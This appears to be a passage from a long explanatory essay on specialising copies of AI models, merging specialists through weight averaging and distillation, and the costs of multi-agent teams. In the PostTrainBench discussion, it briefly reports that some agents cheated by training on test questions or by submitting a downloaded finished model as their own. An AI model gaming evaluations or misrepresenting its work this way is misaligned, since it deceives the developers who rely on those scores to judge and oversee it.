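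The other three variants trained only in their own domains. Of their twelve scores in other domains, six rose by more than 0.7 points (the most that a domain score changed when Chang and colleagues repeated a test), three barely changed and three fell. The largest rise was 9.1 points, but the STEM specialist lost 35.4 points on screens, the image specialist lost 15.2 on documents and the spatial specialist lost 7.7 on STEM.

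All three therefore fit Hoel's principle that adapting a network to one thing makes it worse at something else. But each also improved at something it hadn't trained for.

### Forgetting

A model forgets because the same weights serve many skills. Training on mathematics problems favours any change to the weights that helps with mathematics, even if it makes the model worse at finding buttons on a screen. Developers can mix in some of the earlier training data or penalise the copy for moving too far from its parent, but both methods tend to slow learning of the new skill.

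A model can score low on a task it is still able to do. To find a button, a model has to give the button's position in an exact format, and after weeks of training on proofs it might get the format wrong. A few examples in its context might then restore much of the score. We can't tell from the table whether the STEM specialist has lost the ability or is getting the format wrong.

Researchers who compare the two stages of fine-tuning tend to find that reinforcement learning disturbs old skills less than supervised training does, probably because in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers. Suppose a model solves a type of problem by one method 30% of the time, by another method 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. If all the supervised examples use the second method, supervised training has to make a very rare method the usual one. Reinforcement learning will mostly strengthen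 the first method, which takes a smaller change.

The document specialist offers a small test of this, because it differs from the broadly trained model only by reinforcement learning. It lost 1.2 points on screen tasks but gained in the other three domains it wasn't training for, including 6.8 points on STEM. The three narrow specialists, which had supervised training first, each lost far more in at least one domain. This fits the general finding, but it is only one case, and reading charts may have more in common with the other domains than writing proofs has with clicking buttons.

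Forgetting in a copy doesn't affect the parent. To find buttons, users can choose the parent, which still scores 51.3, or the screen specialist, which scores 79.7, instead of the STEM specialist.

Forgetting matters if some of a copy's work needs the skill it lost. The STEM specialist gains 14.6 points on STEM tasks and loses 35.4 on screen tasks, so it outperforms its parent on a mixture of the two only if screen tasks make up less than 14.6/(14.6 + 35.4), or about 29%, of the work. For the image specialist, the limit on document tasks is about 35%. Most engineering and accounting jobs involve reading documents and using software, so a developer who trains a copy too narrowly could easily make it worse than its parent at the whole job.

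### Skill files written by people and by models

If an AI could do the specialising itself, a developer wouldn't need a team of experts for every job. The easiest version to test is a model writing its own instructions.

*SkillsBench* (2026) tests "skills", AI developers' term for packs of files that explain how to do a kind of task. Its tasks come from fields such as science, finance, software and office work, and a program checks each result. The AI works without a skill in one condition and with a skill prepared by people in another. In a third, the model writes a skill in one session, and a fresh instance then attempts the task with that skill but none of the first session's reasoning.

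Instruction files written by people raised the success rate by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points across three combinations of model and software, compared with no instructions. Files the models wrote themselves lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Good instructions can apparently improve performance a great deal without any training.

*FinSkillBench* (2026), which tests AIs on investment management, offers a reasonable explanation. An AI that has to work out a useful lesson, write it down, reload it and finish the task within 12 turns has fewer turns for the task itself, and nobody has checked whether the lesson is right. A file that an AI tests and corrects over many tasks might do better, but *FinSkillBench* didn't try this.

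A later experiment, *Skill∞* (2026), started from a generic skill file and improved it automatically. On SkillsBench tasks, the AI succeeded 45.5% of the time with no file, 42.9% with a file it wrote itself, 56.4% with a human-prepared file and 60.7% with the automatically improved one. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out that the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions, so these figures can be compared with one another but not with the earlier results. The original result was therefore mostly about first drafts, and a model with a reliable way to test its drafts can produce better skill files than people do.

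Expert instructions were also more useful in some fields than in others. In the same experiment, human-prepared files beat the model's own by 24 points in natural science, 23 in cybersecurity and 20 in finance, but by only 3 in office work, presumably because the model already had most of the relevant knowledge there.

### Agents that train other models

Changing the weights is harder to delegate to an AI agent. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a small model, a target test, one GPU and ten hours. The model has had general training but hasn't yet learned to follow instructions well. The agent must find data, choose a method, write the code and submit a trained model. With four small models and seven tests, each agent makes 28 specialists.

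In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B to write short computer programs. Claude gathered 203,178 examples and began training an adapter, but the training timed out at 38% complete. With under four hours left, Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a round of training and found a missing file, and the trained model scored 28.7%. A last round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%, up from zero at the start. The agent cost $4.62 to run, and the GPU cost at most about $30.

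At that price, a speciality that was good enough would pay for itself even in a rare job that uses five copies. This one wasn't good enough, given that the companies' own instruction-following versions of the four small models average 71.5% on the same test.

The overall scores were also modest at first. In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2, compared with 7.5 for the untrained models and 51.1 for the companies' versions. Putting a few worked examples in the untrained models' context raised their average to 18.1, so most of the agent's improvement in ten hours could have been achieved with almost no effort.

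Agents have improved a lot since then. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 36.2 with ordinary agent software. GLM-5.2 scores only 31.7 with ordinary software, but 39.0 with the TrainExplorer system. Agents left to themselves usually pick a familiar training method and keep adjusting it. TrainExplorer first plans from a library of more than 300 research papers, then changes one part of the training at a time to identify which change helped. It switched strategy in 37.5% of cases, compared with 9.5% for the ordinary software.

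These specialists still lose to generalists on most of the tests. Each of the companies' versions is a single model that takes all seven tests, while an agent trains a separate model for each test. Even so, TrainExplorer's specialists win only on function calling (turning a request into an exactly correct command for another program), where they score 92.0 against 85.0. They score 11.4 against 29.2 on competition mathematics and 34.7 against 70.2 on creative writing. The companies used thousands of GPU-hours, so at this scale the amount and quality of training seem to matter more than how narrow it is.

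Rank and colleagues also caught some agents cheating by training the model on the test questions, and others by downloading a company's finished model and submitting it as their own. Such runs get the untrained model's score. A developer who lets an AI specialise its own copies will need tests that the AI can't see or alter.

A parent might do better by first making a copy that specialises in training other models. In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GLM-5.3 on 350 complete records of training experiments, which raised its score on six PostTrainBench tasks from 36.6 to 45.6. The score rose to 48.2 when they left out the steps where the agent in the record had made a poor decision, which GLM-5.3 helped to identify. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) takes a similar approach and generates practice tasks on a larger scale.

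However, none of these agents was training a copy of itself. A strong agent can write good training examples for a weak model because it already knows the answers, but it has much less to teach a copy that has the same knowledge. To improve the copy, the agent must either get new data from elsewhere or use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

### When the parent is already good

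The main objection to specialising is that it adds little when the generalist is already strong. *MMPostTrainBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. It reports a similar contest, but with a parent that companies would actually use. This model had 30 billion weights and could already follow instructions and understand images, sound and video. Agents had eight GPUs and, by default, 24 hours to improve it at one of eight tasks.

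The agents mostly failed to improve on the parent. In 25 of the 48 combinations of agent and task, the average result was worse than the parent's, and the best agent gained an average of 0.73 points across the eight tasks. One agent gained 2.8 points on questions about images, while another lost 11 on questions about videos. Some of the variants also got worse at tasks outside their speciality.

Part of this was bad judgement about which version to keep. The agents' final submissions scored up to 5.4 points below the best version they had made. A developer who still has the unchanged parent can easily guard against this by using the parent until a variant beats it on a separate test. This rule helps avoid losses but doesn't ensure that a variant gains a speciality. Liu and colleagues built the rule into an improved system, along with better record-keeping, and the system raised the accuracy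 of one agent's submissions by up to 7.75 points.

More effort produces gains even when the parent is strong. RadixArk's variant beat its parent on all seven tests the company reports. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of long and very difficult computer tasks, the score rose from 5.6% to 12.0%. The other gains were between 0.4 and 4.0 points, with the smallest on a broad test of academic questions.

A small gain can still be worthwhile when the success rate is already high. On a test of software repairs, the parent succeeded 91.3% of the time and the variant 94.7%. The gain is only 3.4 points, but it removes about 39% of the failures, each of which someone would have to find and fix. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, the variant succeeded more than twice as often as the parent but still failed 88% of the time, so it could not yet be trusted to do such work unsupervised.

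Another answer to the objection is that a specialist can be cheaper. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes a variant for finance, law, consulting and operations that outscores Claude Fable 5 on the company's own tests and costs $0.13 per task, compared with $8.19 for Fable 5. Most of the saving comes from choosing a small parent, GLM-5.3 Flash, which is already cheap. Specialising reduced token use by 6.5% and raised scores by an average of 4.1 points over six tests, which helps to make the small model good enough to use.

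A specialised copy gains most where its parent does badly and there is a clear way to improve. In function calling, finding items on a screen and long computer tasks, a program can check the results. In natural science and finance, experts can supply knowledge that the model lacks. The copy gains least in general reasoning and ordinary office work, where a strong parent has already had much of the relevant training.

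A new general model can also outperform a specialist made from an older one. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.4 scored 19.0 with ordinary software and 26.9 with AutoTrainess, a set of tools that incorporates human expertise in training models. The next general model, GPT-5.5, scored 27.2 without those tools. In this case, the specialised tools raised the score about as much as one new release did. A developer can give the same tools or skill files to the new model straight away, but an adapter or fine-tuned weights usually won't work with it, so the developer has to pay for that training again.

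## Whether the specialists' skills can be put back into one model

By 2026, several AI developers were making specialists as a step towards a better generalist. They copied one model, trained each copy in a different field, and then trained a single model to do what all the copies could do. If this works, the copying argument's fifth premise, that what the copies learn can return to one model, is true, and every instance can have every speciality.

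DeepSeek (2026) made its V4 models this way. For each field, such as mathematics or programming, it fine-tuned a copy on examples and then with reinforcement learning. It used more than ten of these specialists to train the final model. DeepSeek dropped the stage of reinforcement learning over a mixture of fields that it had relied on for its previous model.

Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 250 billion weights, built using twelve specialists. Three cover reasoning and five the use of tools and computers. The other four cover following instructions, matching human preferences, safety, and declining to answer when the model doesn't know.

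Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven specialists that were trained separately for a practical reason. The company had 13 kinds of automatic checker for its training tasks, some much slower or noisier than others, and training on all of them at once would have combined their problems in a single run. It grouped the checkers into six reinforcement learning runs, one for each of the first six specialists, and made the seventh, for software engineering, by fine-tuning on successful repairs.

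All three developers thought the results good enough to release. But Upstage and Motif Technologies compare their finished models with other companies' models rather than with their own specialists, so their scores don't show how much skill was lost in combining the specialists.

### Averaging the weights

The simplest way to consolidate specialists is weight merging, which combines their weights arithmetically. Let θ be the parent's weights and Δ₁ to Δ_K the changes that training made in each of *K* specialists. Averaging the parent with all the specialists gives

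θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K)/(*K* + 1).

With six specialists, the merged model gets one seventh of each change. This can work well if the specialists are still close to the parent, but a seventh of a large change may bring much less than a seventh of the skill. Suppose a skill depends on the product of two weights, and training moved both from 0 to 1. A seventh of the way there, the product is 1/7 × 1/7, or about 2% of its final value.

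A developer could add the specialists' weight changes together instead of averaging them, but each change would then affect the model's output on the other specialists' tasks. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this causes errors. Given an input *x* to a layer with original weights *W*, a mathematics specialist produces (*W* + Δ_maths)*x*. A model with both changes produces (*W* + Δ_maths + Δ_code)*x*, which differs from the specialist's output by Δ_code*x*. This error tends to be larger the more the programming specialist's weights differ from the parent's.

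More careful methods reduce the interference. One, TIES, keeps only the largest fifth of each specialist's changes and resolves conflicts where two specialists moved the same weight in opposite directions.

### On-policy distillation

The main alternative is to train one student model to imitate the specialists, its teachers. The obvious way is to fine-tune the student on answers the teachers write. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) explains that a student trained this way gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. It learns to continue its teachers' text, but in use it has to continue its own, mistakes included.

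In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer itself. If the prompt is about medicine, the medical specialist then computes its own probabilities for the next token at each point in the student's answer. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the teacher for each prompt is the specialist in that prompt's field.

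The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the student gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the teacher gives it *q*(*v*), then

KL(student‖teacher) = Σ *p*(*v*) ln[*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)],

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and the student has written "The capital of Australia is".

| Next word | Student | Teacher | Contribution to the divergence |
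|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.235 |
| Sydney | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.555 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) = 0 |

The total is about 0.32, and it is above zero because of "Sydney". If an update moves the student to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the divergence falls to about 0.05. It reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

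The order of the two models in the KL divergence affects what the student learns. KL(student‖teacher) weights each word by how likely the student is to write it, so the student mainly learns to avoid words the teacher is unlikely to write. KL(teacher‖student) would penalise the student for giving low probability to any word the teacher might write, which encourages it to spread its probability widely.

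Real vocabularies are much larger. Solar Open 2's has 196,608 tokens, and Upstage and DeepSeek both compare the models over the full vocabulary at every position. Motif Technologies compares them only on the token the student generated. If that was "Sydney", the signal is ln(0.1/0.4), or about −1.39, so training makes "Sydney" less likely. Zhang points out that a negative signal doesn't show which token the student should generate instead. Averaged over many samples, the signal moves the student in the right direction, but it is noisier than a full comparison, and DeepSeek says the noise often makes training unstable.

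Upstage uses only the divergence and gives no extra reward for correct answers. This gives up the chance to surpass the teachers, which Upstage accepts because its aim is to match them.

### Six specialists and one student

*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the specialists' skill survives when they are combined into one model. Most of the researchers work at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. They made six specialists from a version of a Qwen model with 35 billion weights, giving each one large-scale supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. The table gives scores in each field, with each specialist tested only in its own.

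| Field | Parent | Specialists | Weight averaging | Best weight merging (TIES) | Best earlier distillation (IM-MOPD) | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 71.70 | 75.73 | 73.04 | 72.54 | 75.09 | 75.60 |
| Perception | 59.30 | 61.63 | 60.11 | 60.22 | 61.41 | 62.90 |
| Business agent | 72.90 | 74.56 | 71.94 | 72.20 | 73.49 | 74.30 |
| Business knowledge | 76.94 | 81.33 | 80.21 | 83.06 | 81.49 | 80.90 |
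| General reasoning | 75.26 | 79.22 | 74.40 | 75.15 | 77.57 | 78.90 |
| Domain reasoning | 64.50 | 69.57 | 66.07 | 66.50 | 68.66 | 68.80 |
| Mean | 70.10 | 73.67 | 70.96 | 71.61 | 72.95 | 73.57 |
| Gain recovered | 0% | 100% | 24.1% | 42.3% | 79.8% | 97.0% |

With the full recipe, the student recovered 97.0% of the specialists' average gain and outperformed the perception specialist. If it had only equalled that specialist, it would have recovered about 91%. It kept about 84% of the gain in business agent work and 85% in domain reasoning.

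Weight averaging recovered about three quarters of the gain in business knowledge, but it left the model worse than its parent at general reasoning and agent work. To investigate, Liang and colleagues gradually moved the parent's weights towards each specialist's. Most of the improvement in business knowledge came early. In the other two fields, performance improved little or even fell until the weights had nearly reached the specialist's.

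Consolidation was hard mainly because the specialists had diverged far from the parent. The researchers measured this by taking the 32 tokens each model rated most likely at a given point and counting how many were on both lists. The parent shared 85.5% with the perception specialist but only 68.8% with the general reasoning specialist. When the lists differ this much, the teacher gives high probability to tokens that the student rates as very unlikely, which makes it difficult for the student to learn from the teacher's corrections.

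The recipe makes four changes to ordinary multi-teacher distillation:

- The student starts from the average of the parent and all the specialists. This average is a poor final model, but it has more likely tokens in common with every teacher.
- Training concentrates on prompts that a specialist gets right and the parent gets wrong, and later repeats prompts that the student still fails.
- Every specialist has equal weight. General reasoning answers average 5,500 tokens and perception answers 1,100, so counting every token equally would give the first specialist five times the influence for the same number of prompts.
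- A frozen copy of the starting model acts as an extra teacher, on prompts the parent could already answer, to keep the student from drifting.

These four changes raised recovery to 91.3%. Starting from the parent instead of the average reduced it to 71.4%, and using random prompts to 77.4%. Counting all tokens equally reduced it to about 61%, as did removing the frozen teacher. Reversing the KL divergence reduced it the most, to 44.6%.

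With random prompts, the student also agreed more closely with its teachers but learned less, presumably because the models already agreed on most of those prompts. A developer who tracked only the divergence between student and teachers would have chosen the worse method.

General reasoning still lagged after this stage, and more of the same training hardly helped. So the researchers averaged the general reasoning specialist into the student a second time. This made the student less like the domain reasoning specialist, so they brought that specialist back as a teacher too and ran ten more updates. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, the student's score rose from 73.25 to 82.60, compared with the specialist's 85.00. Its scores for business knowledge and domain reasoning each fell by about a point.

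The whole process took about 585 GPU-hours, or under $2,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. Training RadixArk's single variant took more than a hundred times as many GPU-hours. Making good specialists may therefore cost far more than combining them into one model.

The results for the six specialists have some weaknesses as evidence, because the specialists gained only 3.57 points on average, four of the six fields use private tests, and the researchers ran the rival methods themselves. They also tried a fully public setup with a 4-billion-weight model and five specialists. The gain there was much larger, with the parent averaging 44.1 and the specialists 71.0. The new recipe recovered 97.5% of that gain and the best earlier method recovered 94.1%, so the recipe's advantage was much smaller than with the six specialists.

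The student was again weaker in one field, medicine, than its average suggests. The parent scored 69.5 there, the medical specialist 80.7 and the student 77.3, so the student kept only about 70% of the specialist's gain. In tool use, the student scored 69.3, better than the tool-use specialist's 66.7. Someone who mostly wanted medical answers would still do better with the medical specialist.

### Specialists that stay close to their parent

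If distance from the parent makes a specialist hard to learn from, a developer should prefer training that moves the weights less. *Train4Merge* (Huang, Huang et al., 2026) tested this by making two teachers for each of three fields, all from the same 9-billion-weight parent. One teacher in each pair learned from examples and the other by reinforcement learning, and the researchers chose versions with similar scores.

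The difference was clearest in operating a phone, where the parent succeeded in 62 of 351 attempts. The teacher trained on examples succeeded in 80 and its student in 70. The reinforcement learning teacher succeeded in 82 and its student in 85. The teachers were almost equally good, but the one trained on examples passed on less than half of its gain over the parent, while the reinforcement learning teacher passed on all of its gain.

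A third teacher, trained with supervised learning and then reinforcement learning, also succeeded 82 times. The three teachers' weights had moved 2.27, 1.77 and 0.53 from the parent's, and the teacher trained only with reinforcement learning had moved least. Their students recovered 44%, 65% and 115% of the gain, respectively. Three teachers are too few to establish a rule, but students recovered more when their teachers had moved less, as one would expect if distance were the problem.

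When one student was trained on all three fields, recovery was 138% with the reinforcement learning teachers and 85% with the others. Those percentages exaggerate the difference because the reinforcement learning teachers had gained less. The students' average scores were 60.04 and 58.97, respectively. Huang and colleagues picked each student's best checkpoint using the same tests they report, which probably raises all the student scores somewhat.

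The public experiment by Liang and colleagues fits this fairly well. The medical and legal specialists learned from examples, and the student fell short of both. The finance and instruction-following specialists learned through reinforcement learning, and the student had matched both by the end of the main stage. The tool-use specialist is an exception, since it also learned from examples but the student did not fall short of it. There may be a conflict for fields such as medicine, where a specialist needs a lot of new knowledge that reinforcement learning alone may not be able to supply.

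When specialists have barely moved, consolidation may not need training at all. Yang and colleagues combined a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist made from Olmo 3 7B, an open model. Reinforcement learning had changed each weight by only about one step of the 16-bit format that stores it. Each specialist answered 256 practice problems, and the researchers recorded the inputs that reached every layer. They then solved directly for the weights *W* that minimise

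Σ E‖*Wx* − *W_d x*‖²,

where *W_d* is the layer in specialist *d*, the average E is over the inputs *x* that specialist meets, and the sum is over the specialists.

A layer with two inputs shows why this helps. If mathematics uses only the first input and programming only the second, the combined layer can take its first weight from the mathematics specialist and its second from the programming specialist, and it matches each exactly on its own subject. If both subjects use the inputs in the same way, the best solution is just the average of the two layers.

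Over five mathematics and two programming tests, the combined model averaged 61.1, compared with 59.8 for the mathematics specialist and 53.6 for the programming specialist. It had the highest average mostly because it had no weak field, and it was about two points behind the programming specialist on the two programming tests. Adding the specialists' changes together worked about as well on the easier tests. The methods' results differed clearly only on hard competition problems, and each of those tests had 30 problems.

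The wrong behaviour can easily get into a combined model. For example, a small share of the mathematics specialist's answers repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, so they made up a much larger share of the tokens. With these answers included, the combined model did no better than simple addition on one of the hard tests. Removing them closed the gap with the specialist.

### Skills outside the training tasks

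A student can match its teachers on the tasks used for training and still lack some of their ability elsewhere. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) first tested this with a very small model and artificial arithmetic problems. The parent had trained on problems with 2 to 10 steps, and a specialist then trained on problems with 11 to 14. A student learned from the specialist on the same 11-to-14-step problems and picked up 93–96% of the specialist's improvement on them. On problems with 15 to 17 steps, which neither had trained on, it picked up only 76–86%.

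With a real model, Qwen3-8B, students distilled from several mathematics specialists did well on the easier tests but scored 11.2 points below their parent on harder competition problems. A model trained by reinforcement learning on the same mixture lost more, 15.7 points. In a similar experiment with one teacher at a time, the student also forgot less than the specialist it learned from.

The size of these losses depends partly on how Wang and colleagues grouped their tests. They counted a test as outside the training range if at least one specialist scored 97% or less of the parent's score, which guarantees some forgetting among the specialists. The arithmetic experiment doesn't have this problem. Bad teachers can't explain all of the losses either, because a student of the much stronger Qwen3-32B still lost about 3 points on the harder tests.

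Consolidation has a more serious limitation on tasks that need two skills at once. One student learned programming from one teacher and reading long documents from another, and it improved on tests of each skill. But on programming questions about long documents, it scored 44, the same as before training, while its teachers scored 50 and 58. Results for other combinations were mixed. A student trained in programming and tool use improved from 6.6 to 8.1 on repairing real software, and a student trained in mathematics and long documents improved on one combined test and got slightly worse on another.

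These teachers were outside models, not copies of the student, so the student's lower scores aren't surprising. The lack of improvement over the student's earlier version is more worrying, because one of the best reasons to put two specialities into one model is to solve problems that need both without passing work between copies.

Two fairly simple remedies helped. When the researchers made a tenth of the training problems broader and kept Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the student beat its parent on all five mathematics tests. In another experiment, they added programming prompts with the unchanged parent as the teacher. This improved five of eight scores outside the training range and lowered the training-task score by 0.18 points. The frozen teacher in *Branch and Consolidate* serves much the same purpose. Neither experiment tested combining skills, though, and nearly all of the work used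 one 8-billion-weight student with narrow public data.

### What remains of Hanson's doubt

Hanson doubted that there would be an easy way to merge what the specialists had learned. That doubt now looks too strong for a few specialists made from one language model. Simple averaging often fails, much as he expected, but distillation recovers most of the skill, and a developer can keep the specialists in case it needs the rest.

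The same results count against Goldfeder and colleagues' expectation that one set of weights will do each job worse than a specialist. The student was slightly worse than the specialists in most fields and better in a few. Goldfeder and colleagues make an exception for generalists that specialise internally. That could cover Kuaishou's large model, which sends each token to a few of its many submodels, but not the 4-billion-weight model, which uses all its weights for every token.

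If consolidation gives one model nearly all the skill of its specialists, a company can run ordinary instances of that model for most jobs, and the specialists need to exist only during training. Shulman's resets would also become less wasteful, because operators could restart every copy from a shared model that includes what the others learned. But that model might also take on unwanted traits from the specialists.

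All of this evidence comes from small groups of specialists. DeepSeek says its software can handle an "effectively unbounded" number of teachers, but that refers to storing and loading them, not to how much one student can learn. Liang and colleagues have used their recipe on dozens of specialists within the company but haven't published scores. They report that training long enough for the slowest fields becomes expensive.

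Computing power might not be the main obstacle to merging many more specialists. The main stage of their recipe took about 92 GPU-hours per specialist, so at the same rate a thousand specialists would take 92,000 GPU-hours and cost about $275,000. But the rate might not hold, because averaging a thousand specialists with their parent would leave only about a thousandth of each specialist's changes. The student would then lose most of its head start, which was worth 20 percentage points with six specialists. The specialists would also have many more chances to interfere with one another.

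Dwarkesh's firm would have a harder task, because its copies would learn on the job. In these experiments, developers chose what each specialist would learn, trained it, and ran the consolidation. They also had suitable prompts ready, and *Branch and Consolidate* relied on knowing which ones the specialist got right and the parent got wrong. A copy that has worked for one client for six months may have learned a lot that nobody has written a test for. None of these studies combined what thousands of working copies had learned into one model.

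A developer might try this with some of the methods Zhang surveys, in which the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra material in its context, such as worked answers. The student learns to respond as if it had that material. In principle, an instance with six months of notes could teach one without them, even though the teacher's weights had never changed. Whether this works depends on how much of the benefit the student can reproduce without the notes. A better way of handling tax disputes might transfer well, while the details of a particular client's accounts would probably be easier to keep in a file.

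## Whether teams of copies coordinate more cheaply than teams of people

Even a model that has every specialist's skills needs many instances for a very large project, and those instances have to coordinate. Dwarkesh expects copies to do this with almost no miscommunication, while Hanson expects them to coordinate only a bit better than other workers. Researchers have now measured quite a lot of this, but nearly always by comparing a team of AI agents with a single agent, not with a team of people. (An agent is an instance that works in steps, using tools such as a web browser and reacting to the results.)

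### Teams and single agents on the same budget

The most careful comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, who tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. They arranged each model in five ways:

- one agent working alone
- three independent agents, whose answers an aggregator joins together without comparing them
- a coordinator that assigns work to three agents and checks what they send back
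- three agents that debate with one another for three rounds
- a hybrid, with a coordinator and some direct messages between the agents.

One model became unavailable before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and reasoning budget. This matters because a team that has a larger budget will often win for that reason alone.

The table gives one agent's success rate and the relative change with two kinds of team.

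| Task | One agent | Independent agents | With a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal commands | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Debating teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Across all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3%, so the kind of task mattered far more than whether a team did it.

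Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the coordinator combines their findings. A lone agent went through the sources one after another and covered too few of them.

The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the one before. A lone agent makes a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, leaving only the third agent to do anything useful.

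### Where the effort went

Kim and colleagues measure overhead in extra turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average. Independent agents took 58% more in total, debating agents 263% more, coordinated agents 285% more and hybrid teams 515% more. Every setup used about 4,800 reasoning tokens, so the single agent had roughly 670 per turn, while the hybrid team had 110 and used much of its reasoning on short exchanges. Success per token with a coordinator was also a third of the single agent's, and in hybrid teams it was a fifth, so the teams probably used many extra tokens that the matched budget didn't cover.

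The number of turns rose roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.72. At that rate, doubling a large team multiplies its turns by about 3.3, close to the fourfold increase in Brooks's count of pairs. But the formula comes from teams of at most four, counting the coordinator. In a smaller experiment with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and coordinated teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also finds that efficiency per token changes non-linearly with team size, and proposes limiting which agents can communicate with each other.

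In the paper, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for debating agents, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for coordinated ones. Independent agents amplify errors more than coordinated ones because their mistakes go straight into the joint answer, while a coordinator can catch mistakes first. Independent agents left out something they needed to remember in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% for agents with a coordinator.

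The "17.2 times" figure is an estimate, from records of the agents' work, of the extra effort that coordination failures cause, not a ratio of wrong answers. Independent teams failed at 63% of tasks and single agents at 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences between the teams, error amplification on its own had no statistically significant effect on success.

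### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents makes results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that a team solves 18% of the tasks a single agent would fail and fails 22% of the tasks that agent would solve. If the agent alone solves 35 tasks in a hundred, the team gains 11.7 and loses 7.7, so it solves four more. If the agent alone solves 60, the team gains 7.2 and loses 13.2, so it solves six fewer. The gains and losses are equal when the agent's success rate is 18/(18 + 22), or 45%.

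This also shows why the threshold should vary with how well the agents coordinate. If better coordination cut the share of spoiled tasks from 22% to 6%, using a team would help until a single agent scored 75% on its own.

The statistics behind the threshold are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The term for falling returns has a *p*-value of 0.004 if all 260 results are treated as independent, but 0.105 in a test that accounts for their coming from only six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues say the finding holds under the stricter test, but the main term that remains significant shows only that teams do well on tasks where single agents do well. Another term that remains significant gives the claim some support, since it shows that teams that amplify errors lose more on tasks one agent already does well. The threshold also matched 15 of 16 results on software repairs and terminal commands.

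A third claim is that teams do worse when a task involves many tools, because splitting the budget leaves each agent too little to learn its tools. This claim has the same weakness. Its *p*-value rises from 0.002 to 0.205 on the stricter test, and the office tasks, which had the most tools (16), were among the few where debating helped.

The full statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it (a cross-validated *R*² of 0.373). It is better at choosing between teams, identifying the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases. In a follow-up with three newer AI models, it predicted that hybrid teams would be best at web research for all three, but they weren't best for any of them.

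With the best team, the success rates of those newer models rose from 45% to 48% (GPT-5.2), from 36% to 50% (Gemini 3 Pro) and from 34% to 48% (Gemini 3 Flash). The main study used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and weaker models, all well out of date by late 2026. More importantly for the copying argument, Kim and colleagues built nearly every team from identical copies of one model with different role prompts, rather than from specialised variants.

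### What working teams have built, and for how much

In Anthropic's early research system, one Claude Opus 4 agent directed several helpers that searched in parallel. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that the system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone in Anthropic's tests and used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. According to ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude*, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain could therefore have come from using more tokens, which Kim and colleagues tried to rule out as an explanation. The helpers also ran on a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, so the team wasn't made up of copies of one model.

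Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that teams of agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The extra tokens go towards giving several agents the same background, sending messages between them and summarising results when one agent hands over to another, all of which are still needed when the agents are copies with the same weights.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini gave 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 the much larger job of writing a compiler that could compile the Linux operating system. A compiler translates a program into instructions a computer can run. The agents worked without a coordinator. Each claimed a task by writing a file to a shared folder, did the work and merged its changes with the others'. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just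 under $20,000.

They read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, or about a million read and 70,000 written per session. Some of that reading was coordination, because they started every session with an empty context and had to find out what had been done in the others.

The work went well while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, since each agent could pick a different one. But compiling Linux was a single task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. The team made progress again after a person, Carlini, found a way to divide the task. He used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the files and the agents' compiler for a random few, so that different agents met different bugs.

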